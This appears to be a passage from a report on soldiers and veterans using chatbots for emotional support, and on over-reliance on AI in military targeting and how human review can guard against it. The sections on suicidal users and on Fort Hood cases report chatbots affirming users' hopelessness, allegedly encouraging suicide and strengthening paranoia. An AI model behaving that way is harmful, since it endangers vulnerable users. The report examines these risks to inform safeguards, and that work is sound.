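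Fear for their careers is the best-documented reason soldiers and veterans hide mental health problems or avoid care. US troops fill in official health forms before and after they deploy, and the answers go into their military records. They fear that a bad answer could lose them a posting or a security clearance. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, a study of troops who deployed to Afghanistan in 2007, found that more than half of those with a recent diagnosis gave no sign of it on the form. In Ipsos' *Veterans’ Opinions on Mental Health Care* (2025), a survey of 525 American veterans, 20 per cent had at some point worried that getting care would lead people to judge them or would harm their careers, and 17 per cent had wanted to handle the problem alone.

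Others want help and can't get it. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs health care for former US troops. Its facilities reported more than 4,400 severe staffing shortages across all kinds of jobs in the 2025 fiscal year, 50 per cent more than before, according to The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation that covers the military. The War Horse also interviewed Phoebe Ervin, an Army reserve veteran whose VA therapist of 16 years told her their one-on-one sessions had gone on too long. When something brought back memories of Iraq a few weeks later, she had nobody to talk to.

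Even a well-staffed clinic closes at night, and the nearest chaplain may be at another base. In *Knowing when to seek real help*, an article from the Army hospital at Fort Hood in Texas, Minnie (2026) quotes an anonymous user who said "AI listens longer" and found that people were often unavailable when things were worst.

Researchers tried to use this appeal well before ChatGPT. *Clinical Virtual Reality tools to advance the prevention, assessment, and treatment* describes SimCoach, an online character for troops and veterans wary of seeing a clinician. It asked anonymous screening questions, gave information about PTSD and could direct people to live care.

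### Telling a virtual interviewer

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested whether service members would admit more symptoms to an animated interviewer on a screen than on a form. The interviewer asked questions aloud, nodded and said things such as "I'm sorry to hear that". It began with small talk, moved on to symptoms and ended with cheerful subjects.

The first study took place in 2013 with members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Each person answered questions about three core symptoms of PTSD: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. They answered on the official form, on an anonymous version of it, and in the interview. The second study, of current and former service members, left out the official form.

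| Average number of symptoms reported, out of three | First study (24 people) | Second study (126 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Official form | 0.25 | Not used |
| Anonymous form | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| Virtual interviewer | 0.79 | 1.21 |

In the first study, the 24 participants together reported about 6 symptoms on the official form, 8 on the anonymous one and 19 in the interview. Anonymity alone made no significant difference, so Lucas and colleagues think the interviewer's friendly manner helped people open up.

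The wording may also have led people to report more symptoms to the interviewer. The forms asked for a yes or no, while the interviewer invited people to talk about "any times" they had felt jumpy. When the second study used the same wording for both, the gap shrank from 0.46 of a symptom to 0.16. If the interviewer made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. Everyone also completed the anonymous form first, which gave them time to think before the interview.

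People with mild symptoms on a separate questionnaire reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the anonymous form, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. People with more severe symptoms reported about the same number either way. An interviewer of this kind might find people whom a form would miss, though the researchers didn't check the answers against a clinician's diagnosis.

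Only about 16 of the 126 participants in the second study were still serving, judging by the published averages for serving members and veterans. They reported far fewer symptoms than the veterans, whichever method the researchers used.

These studies are often the best evidence available that soldiers will talk to a machine, but they provide little evidence about treatment. The interviewer followed a planned set of questions, whereas a modern chatbot can discuss anything for hours. Nobody measured whether participants felt better or sought care. The researchers had also promised that no one outside their team would see the recordings, which probably affected how openly participants spoke. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports on an earlier experiment in which members of the public were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no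 human was watching.

### An Iraq veteran and Grok

Casey Elliott, who hunted roadside bombs in Iraq in 2004, writes in *I once made my VA therapist cry* (2026) that he started using Grok, xAI's chatbot, by insulting it for fun. He then tried to shock it with the worst things he had seen. It kept answering, without the awkward silences, pity or offers of scripture he had come to expect from people.

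Elliott had been seeing a human therapist through the VA since 2016, but he held a lot back. He feared that saying the wrong thing would have consequences he couldn't foresee, and after he once saw his therapist in tears, he stopped describing ambushes and explosions. He felt no such duty to protect Grok and told it everything. Grok also introduced him to the idea of moral injury.

At his next therapy session, Elliott talked about something shameful he had done one night in July 2004, which he had never been able to discuss with anyone who wasn't there. Some of his memories now felt like things that were over. If his account is right, talking to the chatbot served as practice for talking to a person.

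Grok couldn't take over from that person. It had only the man's version of events, couldn't see his face and had no responsibility for what happened to him afterwards. When he asked why he had felt guilty for 22 years, it answered that the guilt didn't mean he was failing. A therapist who knew what he had done might have said the same, or might have spent months working through whether some of the guilt was deserved and what he could do about it.

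SOAA's *AI Helps U.S. Marine Corps Veteran Face Iraq* describes another case, a former Marine named Gilbert who used ChatGPT as a therapist, including around a return visit to Iraq in December 2024. But people are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them than about one that left them worse off, and Elliott had a therapist to go back to. His essay is evidence that this kind of use can go well, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

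### How many people do this

There appears to be no published survey of how many serving soldiers use chatbots for emotional support. The closest is *Social Technology, Mental Health Support and Suicide Prevention* (Bottrell, Fannon and colleagues, 2023), but only 13 per cent of its respondents, about 38 people, were still serving. All of them belonged to an advisory panel run by two government contractors. More than a quarter of those who had urgently needed a mental health provider in the past year said they could not see one in time.

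RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers civilians in an age group that includes the youngest recruits, and *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects figures for civilian adults.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bottrell and colleagues, May 2023 | 296 veterans and service members | 70% unlikely to use a chatbot for mental health support |
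| Ipsos, August 2025 | 525 veterans | 10% likely to use one for mental health care, or already doing so |
| RAND, published June 2026 | Americans aged 12 to 21 | 19.2% had used one for advice when upset, up from 13.1% a year earlier |
| Two studies in *Exploring Real-World Use* | American adults | 24% and 35% had used language models for mental health |

Veterans seem much more reluctant than civilians to use chatbots for emotional support, and fewer than one in 200 in the Ipsos survey said they already did. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because Ipsos asked about chatbots as a form of "mental health care", and a veteran who writes to Grok about Iraq may not call it that. Veterans are also older on average than soldiers. A force that recruits 18-year-olds and gives them all access to a chatbot could easily have higher use than either military survey suggests, though this is still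 a guess. Asking friends or commanders wouldn't give a reliable answer either, since most of the young people in RAND's survey had told nobody about their use.

### Benefit and dependence among civilians

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls Therabot the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. In the trial, 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used Therabot for four weeks while 104 others waited for access. Symptoms among users with depression fell by an average of 51 per cent.

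This is a large improvement, but a comparison with a waiting list can't show that the chatbot did better than a sympathetic person or a good self-help book. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which nobody does for a soldier using a chatbot alone. PTSD Resolution, a British charity that provides human therapists for veterans and so has an interest in the matter, notes that Therabot's creator thinks it is two or three years from general use and will still need constant human oversight then.

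Older trials are a poor guide to today's products. Reviews have often been positive, but *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* points out that most of the chatbots in those reviews chose from prewritten replies. Such a chatbot's replies can be dull or irrelevant, but it can't invent dangerous advice. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised no chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026.

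In 2025, Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less by the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. A soldier on a remote posting could turn to a chatbot out of loneliness and then become lonelier through heavy use.

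Four weeks is also short compared with a nine-month deployment. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, calls the science on chatbots and mental health complex, and Legis1, summarizing the report, adds that much of the research is short-term. A psychiatrist told Time that ending the bond with a chatbot can feel like a breakup or even a bereavement. No study appears to have followed soldiers who lost access to one, for example because their unit moved somewhere without a connection.

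### When the user is suicidal

Chatbots tend to agree with people, which can be dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a soldier writes that the squad would be better off without him. A friend in the squad would know this was untrue, and could tell him so and stay with him. A chatbot has only what he has typed to go on, and its reply may be so sympathetic that it seems to agree with him. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Columbia Magazine that these tools are "constantly affirming and amplifying" the ideas people give them. He thinks this may help explain cases in which chatbots allegedly encouraged suicide by validating a user's hopelessness.

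*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports one such case, now before the courts, in which the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. Developers have since added safeguards. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested the leading chatbots for use by teenagers and found that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but still rated the overall risk unacceptable. Current models are a year newer than those tested. Explicit statements are also easier to handle than hints, and soldiers who have learned to hide symptoms on a form may only hint at them in a chat.

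The most direct military evidence comes from Colonel Amit Gupta, who heads mental health at the Fort Hood hospital. He told Minnie that "we already have had cases" of chatbots strengthening paranoia or encouraging isolation and aggressive or suicidal behaviour. He gave no number and didn't say whether the patients were soldiers. Gupta also says chatbots can provide immediate support and prompt people to seek care, and he expects them to play a larger role because there are too few therapists. In *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots as Experts Warn of Risks* (2026), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous is more cautious, saying common chatbots are "not ready to deliver care" to veterans and stressing the importance of human crisis lines.

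### Who else can read the conversation

What a soldier tells a chatbot has less legal protection than what they tell a therapist, though the chatbot may feel more private. American military law protects what soldiers tell a chaplain in confidence. A military therapist keeps most things private but may have to inform the commander if, for example, a patient may harm someone or endanger a mission. No comparable privilege covers conversations with a chatbot.

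The standard notice on Defense Department computers warns users that their communications aren't private and that the government may monitor and search them. It makes an exception for privileged communications with psychotherapists and clergy, but a chatbot is neither. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon provides ChatGPT Mil for work. There seems to be no public rule on when a commander may read what a soldier typed into GenAI.mil about a marriage or a nightmare. Participants in the virtual-interviewer studies were promised confidentiality, and soldiers may disclose less to an official chatbot if they understand that they have no such promise.

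Soldiers who fear losing a security clearance have good reason to use a private phone instead, but this can expose operational information. A soldier seeking comfort might write that he hasn't slept since his convoy was hit on Tuesday and that his unit goes out again on Friday. A company's servers then hold a record of a recent loss and a future movement. The details that make a memory painful, such as the place, the date and who was there, are often the ones an enemy would want. Elliott's memories were more than twenty years old, so sharing them carried little of this risk.

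Companion apps are now made for active-duty troops too. *'Coach Jeff' is always available. The rest of us should be, too*, a rather promotional column in The Blaze, describes an app launched on Veterans Day 2026 for veterans, active-duty troops and their families. The app has the personality of a former military policeman and can remember details from earlier conversations. The columnist cautions that it isn't a therapist or a crisis service, and the company directs users in crisis to people they trust and to the Veterans Crisis Line. The column cites no trial testing whether the app helps.

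No public US military policy appears to deal specifically with chatbots used for emotional support. State legislatures have moved faster, with around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 signed into law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). These are civilian laws, and they don't cover what a sergeant should do when a soldier on deployment confides in an app.

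### AI in the VA's own care

Veterans who avoid chatbots may still encounter AI at the clinic. *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the VA lists 367 uses of AI and classes 215 of them as high-impact. When a nurse asked one Navy veteran whether AI could take notes during his appointment, he refused because he didn't know how the clinic would use it.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found weak controls on two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which staff use but patients do not. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, 79 were clinical. TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools* reports that 56 of these were for drafting notes, 17 for summarising care and 6 for other purposes.

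The VA had not classed either chatbot as high-impact, so neither had to go through the testing and oversight it required of a specialised note-taking tool. Its leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because chatbots write new documents rather than find existing ones. In mental health care, a chatbot might write a summary that leaves out a patient's remark about suicide, and the next clinician may read only that summary.

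Nobody knows how often such mistakes happen, because the VA's safety reporting system had no way to mark an incident as AI-related and staff couldn't trace which notes a chatbot had drafted. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, VA leaders had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. The department accepted the watchdog's recommendations, one only in principle, and began working with the military's health agency on reporting AI-related events.

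The VA has been more careful with the chatbot it offers veterans. FedScoop's *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* describes a tool that answers questions about benefits and services. The VA states on the website that the tool isn't for emergencies or medical use and asks people not to enter personal information. A veteran in distress could still use it late at night, and it can't connect anyone to a person.

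### Attachment to robots, and the people a chatbot might replace

Soldiers can grow fond of machines that don't talk. For a doctoral study in 2013, Julie Carpenter of the University of Washington interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about the remote-controlled robots they sent towards explosives. Some had named their robots. The specialists described feeling frustration, anger and sometimes sadness when a robot blew up, although they knew it was a tool and that its loss had probably saved someone's life.

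The specialists told Carpenter that these feelings didn't affect their work, but Carpenter still worried that someone might hesitate to send a favourite robot into danger. Interviews can't settle this, because people may not notice their own hesitation or may not want to admit it. Unlike a bomb-disposal robot, a companion app can chat with soldiers about how they slept and may remember their children's names. This could produce a much stronger attachment, but no published study seems to have measured it in soldiers.

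Attachment to a chatbot matters most if it replaces other people. A squad mate who hears about a nightmare may have had the same one, and a sergeant who hears about it can change the guard roster or keep the soldier off the next patrol. If five analysts each confide in a chatbot about the same strike, their commander may never learn that the team has a problem. Gupta warns that relying too much on AI can weaken healthy ways of coping, especially spending time with people.

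For Elliott, the chatbot had the opposite effect and made it easier to talk to his therapist. Both effects are plausible, and a soldier with a trusted therapist or friend is probably more likely to get Elliott's result than one with neither. Researchers could check by asking soldiers who use chatbots how often they confided in another person before they started and how often they do so some months later.

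## What reduces over-reliance and protects personnel

Armed forces can help people catch a machine's mistakes by changing the screen design, the training or the way they organise the work. Researchers have tested screen designs the most, nearly always with civilians. Many of the other safeguards are recommendations that make sense given how people fail, but a force that adopts them should check that they work.

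### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time.

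The ordinary versions showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Each forcing version either made people answer before seeing the advice and then let them change their answer, made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, or made them click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
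| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter without lowering overall accuracy. Some over-reliance remained, since people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three forcing versions worked about equally well. Participants thought them more complex than the ordinary versions but no more difficult.

An analyst using a targeting screen would identify the vehicle from the original image before seeing the software's label. A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 targets adds about eight hours of work, or 25 minutes for each of 20 reviewers, though making a real judgement takes longer than 30 seconds.

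Having people answer before they see the AI's output can also fail. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes people who stopped looking further once the AI agreed with their first answer. An analyst who mistakes a school for a barracks may feel surer if the software makes the same mistake. Other people keep a wrong first answer even when the software is right.

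Staff officers who review a chatbot's plan need a different kind of prompt. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review a plan and a draft that an AI had produced for a writing task. Asking them to find the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and using both prompts together may have been worse than using one. Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a headquarters shouldn't choose its prompts by asking users which they like.

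### What the screen shows

Romeo and Conti found that having software explain its advice often doesn't reduce blind trust and can make misplaced trust worse. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and longer explanations seem more plausible. For example, an analyst who would have doubted the label "missile launcher" on its own might accept it after reading a paragraph about the vehicle's length and wheelbase. Highlighting the suspicious part of a picture draws attention to whatever supports the label. Complicated explanations add to the reader's workload, while very simple ones can be especially misleading when the advice is wrong.

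Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. One experiment in the review, with 731 people solving mazes, found that explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions, probably because people use them when they save effort on a hard task. On a targeting screen, an arrow pointing to supposed launch rails in the original image would probably be more useful than a written explanation, because the analyst can see whether the rails are there.

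Confidence scores have a similar weakness. In the meal experiment, showing people the AI's confidence score did no better than an explanation alone. The score may also be far too high, as it was for the Air Force's experimental targeting program. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that current language models can't reliably estimate their own uncertainty. A more accurate display would report past results, such as "62 of the last 100 labels like this, in similar weather, were correct". But this requires checking which labels were correct, which is hard when the military investigates few strikes.

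Showing each piece of evidence separately has some experimental support. In a study of hiring decisions that Romeo and Conti reviewed, people checked less when a dashboard combined everything into one score, although their decisions weren't measurably worse. A targeting screen could show the image, the intercepted radio traffic and the database record separately and highlight any conflicts. It could still mislead if two sources that seem to agree both come from the same old report.

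The Minab strike is a direct reason for targeting software to show the age of its data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the New York Times, the imagery behind that strike was seven years old. Software could put a date on every image and block a target until someone opens a recent one. Reading a date takes a second, but getting a new image may take hours if every drone is busy. The date must show when the target was last observed, because a record saved yesterday may describe a building nobody has looked at since 2016. Maven's new data check flags some inconsistencies of this kind.

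### Training against over-reliance

Warning people that a system makes mistakes takes almost no time and seems to help a little. In the hiring study (93 participants), those who knew the software could be wrong checked its output more thoroughly. According to another study in the review, such warnings may do nothing for people who have never used AI tools.

More specific instruction should be more useful, though the evidence is indirect. The West Point cadets' good results are consistent with training helping but can't prove it. CSET recommends that operators in lethal operations pass an exam on their system and that units regularly renew their certification. For instance, a Maven analyst should know how much worse Maven's image recognition currently gets in bad weather. Such an exam goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model.

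Practice with planted errors aims to counter the accuracy paradox by keeping people alert. An instructor slips known mistakes into ordinary work and afterwards tells each reviewer which ones they missed. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag. But planted errors are unlikely to restore full attention. In research that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes, people working with even an unreliable system caught fewer errors than people who did the task by hand.

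If one file in 20 is a planted fake, reviewers spend 5 per cent of their time on fake targets. The worst failure is a fake reaching a firing unit, so every planted file needs a hidden tag that blocks a strike order. Trust also depends on when errors occur. Romeo and Conti describe research in which early successes made people tolerant of later errors, while early failures caused lasting distrust. Trainees should therefore see both good and bad advice from the first day.

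Feedback on a reviewer's own error rate may not help them catch the AI's mistakes. In the closest test, a study of 160 students who managed simulated uncrewed vehicles, feedback intended to correct their trust didn't help them recognise wrong recommendations. Individual scores are also unreliable at first. A reviewer who has caught 10 of 13 planted errors scores 77 per cent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 95 per cent. Commanders should use such scores for coaching and avoid ranking people by them.

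Exercises with the tool switched off are meant to preserve the skill of working without it. The case for them rests on research into skill loss. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* notes that automation can change where people look and how often they cross-check. One shift a month without software would take about 3 per cent of the working time of a unit that operates every day. If staff know the date, they can print their maps the night before and learn little about coping with a real jamming attack.

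### Second reviewers and limits on workload

Adding a second reviewer may catch fewer additional mistakes than expected, because people often make less effort when they share a task. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation experiments in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals. In other experiments, people who oversaw automated decisions in a chemical plant checked fewer of them when they had a partner. In one of these, the two partners together checked about as many decisions as one person working alone.

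Suppose a careful reviewer catches 60 per cent of wrong targets. Two equally careful reviewers working independently will together catch 84 per cent. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 40 per cent, the pair will catch 64 per cent, barely more than one careful reviewer and with twice the work. The second reviewer should therefore work from the original evidence, without seeing the first reviewer's answer or the software's label. This is a reasonable precaution, though those experiments mostly concerned people working at the same time rather than one after the other.

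US doctrine has a separate check on the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but The Decoder reports that it is optional. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. It isn't clear whether Central Command used it before Minab.

Another recommendation is to limit the number of targets per reviewer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study didn't test workload limits, but it suggests what happens without them. A limit can fail if a superior raises it under pressure, or if staff treat it as a quota.

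Reviewers also need to be able to say no. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the problem, control over one's own actions (which exhaustion weakens) and the motivation to do the job properly. An analyst who expects a poor evaluation for rejecting too many targets has the formal power to intervene but can't use it freely. A commander could forbid counting refusals against a reviewer, although this might also protect someone who rejects everything.

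Making reviewers accountable may not be enough. Romeo and Conti found no good evidence that it reduces automation bias, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the bias seems to vary with accountability.

CSET and Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend further safeguards for units and the Pentagon. The time costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | How it works | Cost in time | How it can fail |
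|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The commander authorises the software only for certain places, times and conditions | Minutes a day | The weather or the enemy changes and nobody updates the limits |
| Testing before fielding | Testers run the software on realistic cases with known answers, including enemy deception | Weeks, and more after each change of model | The test resembles the last war |
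| Logs | The software records its output, and which evidence each person opened | Almost none for reviewers | Nobody reads them |
| Incident reporting | A Responsible AI Officer in the unit collects errors and passes them on | A few hours a week | People hide mistakes for fear of blame |

### Looking after the reviewers

Rest should protect both civilians and staff, since tired reviewers miss more errors and long working weeks were associated with PTSD symptoms among Air Force drone personnel. Neither finding comes from a trial of shorter hours. Replacing two 12-hour crews with three 8-hour crews would take 50 per cent more people and add a daily handover, during which information can get lost. Rotating people between tasks requires fewer people than adding a third crew. For example, an analyst who has spent the morning looking at bodies in strike footage could spend the afternoon checking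 dates on records.

A debriefing after a strike can cover what the team hit, whether the identification was right and what the software missed. This would give reviewers feedback that many never receive and leave fewer of them wondering. Commanders shouldn't make it compulsory group therapy, as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against offering psychological debriefing to prevent PTSD. Anyone who wants to talk about guilt could see a chaplain or clinician privately, preferably one with the security clearance to hear what happened. Private appointments won't help much if people think asking for one could end their careers.

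Before an operation, the commander can also write down who is responsible for what. A clear understanding of their role and contact with other overseers were among the main things Faas and colleagues' participants wanted. For a targeting staff, naming the person who checks the age of each image would stop everyone from assuming that someone else, or Maven, had done it. But the written list could make a junior analyst the scapegoat for a bad database, so it should also include the duties of the commander, the intelligence agency and the software supplier.

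### A targeting cell of ten people

A hypothetical cell of ten people works a 12-hour shift reviewing targets for planned strikes. Each person spends nine hours on reviews and three on breaks, handovers and a debriefing. The times below are assumptions that a real unit would have to test.

| Order | Who | What they check | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One data officer | Dates and origins of the images and records, and whether the software has been reliable in these conditions | 5 |
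| 2 | Three first reviewers | What the original images show, and only then the software's label | 15 |
| 2 | Two second reviewers | The same images, without the label or the first reviewer's answer | 10 |
| 2 | Two civilian-harm analysts | Who lives, works or studies nearby, using maps and public websites | 10 |
| 3 | One military lawyer | Whether the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm is proportionate | 5 |
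| 4 | The commander | The whole file, including every doubt that anyone raised | 5 |

The checks in the second step happen at the same time, so a simple target takes about half an hour to pass through the cell but uses 50 minutes of staff time. Ten people have 5,400 minutes between them, enough in theory to review 108 simple targets. The commander sets the limit at 80, including four planted errors, which leaves 1,400 minutes for hard cases. Reviewers change places every few hours.

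Suppose the software labels a warehouse as a weapons store. The data officer sees that the newest image is 14 months old and holds the file until a drone takes another. In the new image, the first reviewer sees military lorries at a loading door. The second reviewer also sees a line of people at the other end of the building and writes "possibly food distribution".

The file is now on hold. The two reviewers compare their evidence, and a third person, who hasn't heard either view, looks at the images. A civilian-harm analyst searches for aid agencies in the town. If doubt remains, the cell asks for an hour of live video, and if that doesn't settle it, the warehouse comes off the target list for the day. The commander can't overrule the doubt alone, and putting the target back requires new evidence and the written agreement of a higher headquarters.

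The same rule applies if both reviewers think the building is military but the software labels it civilian. The disagreement is a good reason to spend 20 more minutes on the file, even though the reviewers may well be right. Anyone in the cell, including the most junior analyst, can stop a target.

When a target is urgent, such as a missile launcher about to fire, the commander can't wait half an hour for the normal review. The commander can instead use a short procedure, in which one reviewer looks at live video and the lawyer advises at once. The cell logs each use and examines it at the end of the shift. If the commander uses the short procedure for more than a few targets a day, he or she has to explain why, because otherwise the exception will become the normal procedure.

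### The objection from speed

Forces bought these systems to act faster, and such checks slow them down. In Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026), Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says the question is how fast a country chooses to "run with scissors", or whether it can risk not doing so. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses raised the opposite concern in September, warning Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

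The objection is strong for moving targets, which is why the cell has a short procedure, but much weaker for buildings. Three teams like the imagined one, only 30 people in total, could review 1,140 real targets in five days if each reviewed 76 a shift. That is roughly the number staff had to assess just before the Iran war. The teams would probably run short of recent images and experienced analysts before time, but both problems are easier to solve if the work starts months before a war.

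Even with these checks, the software would save a lot of labour. The Palantir technology chief's figures for the 2003 Iraq war imply at least 6,500 working days to plan about 1,000 targets. The imagined cell would need about 130 person-shifts to review the same number. This comparison overstates the saving because the cell doesn't find the targets or choose the weapons, and the 2003 figure comes from an executive whose company sells the replacement. But even if the checks made the whole process several times slower than Maven allows, it would still be far faster than in 2003.

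More time doesn't guarantee a better review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that some experiments found people relied on automation more under time pressure, while others found the opposite. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes reading the software's explanation may do worse than one who spends five looking at the original image. A commander who has to save time should therefore shorten the discussion of easy cases before dropping the blind second look or the check on the date.
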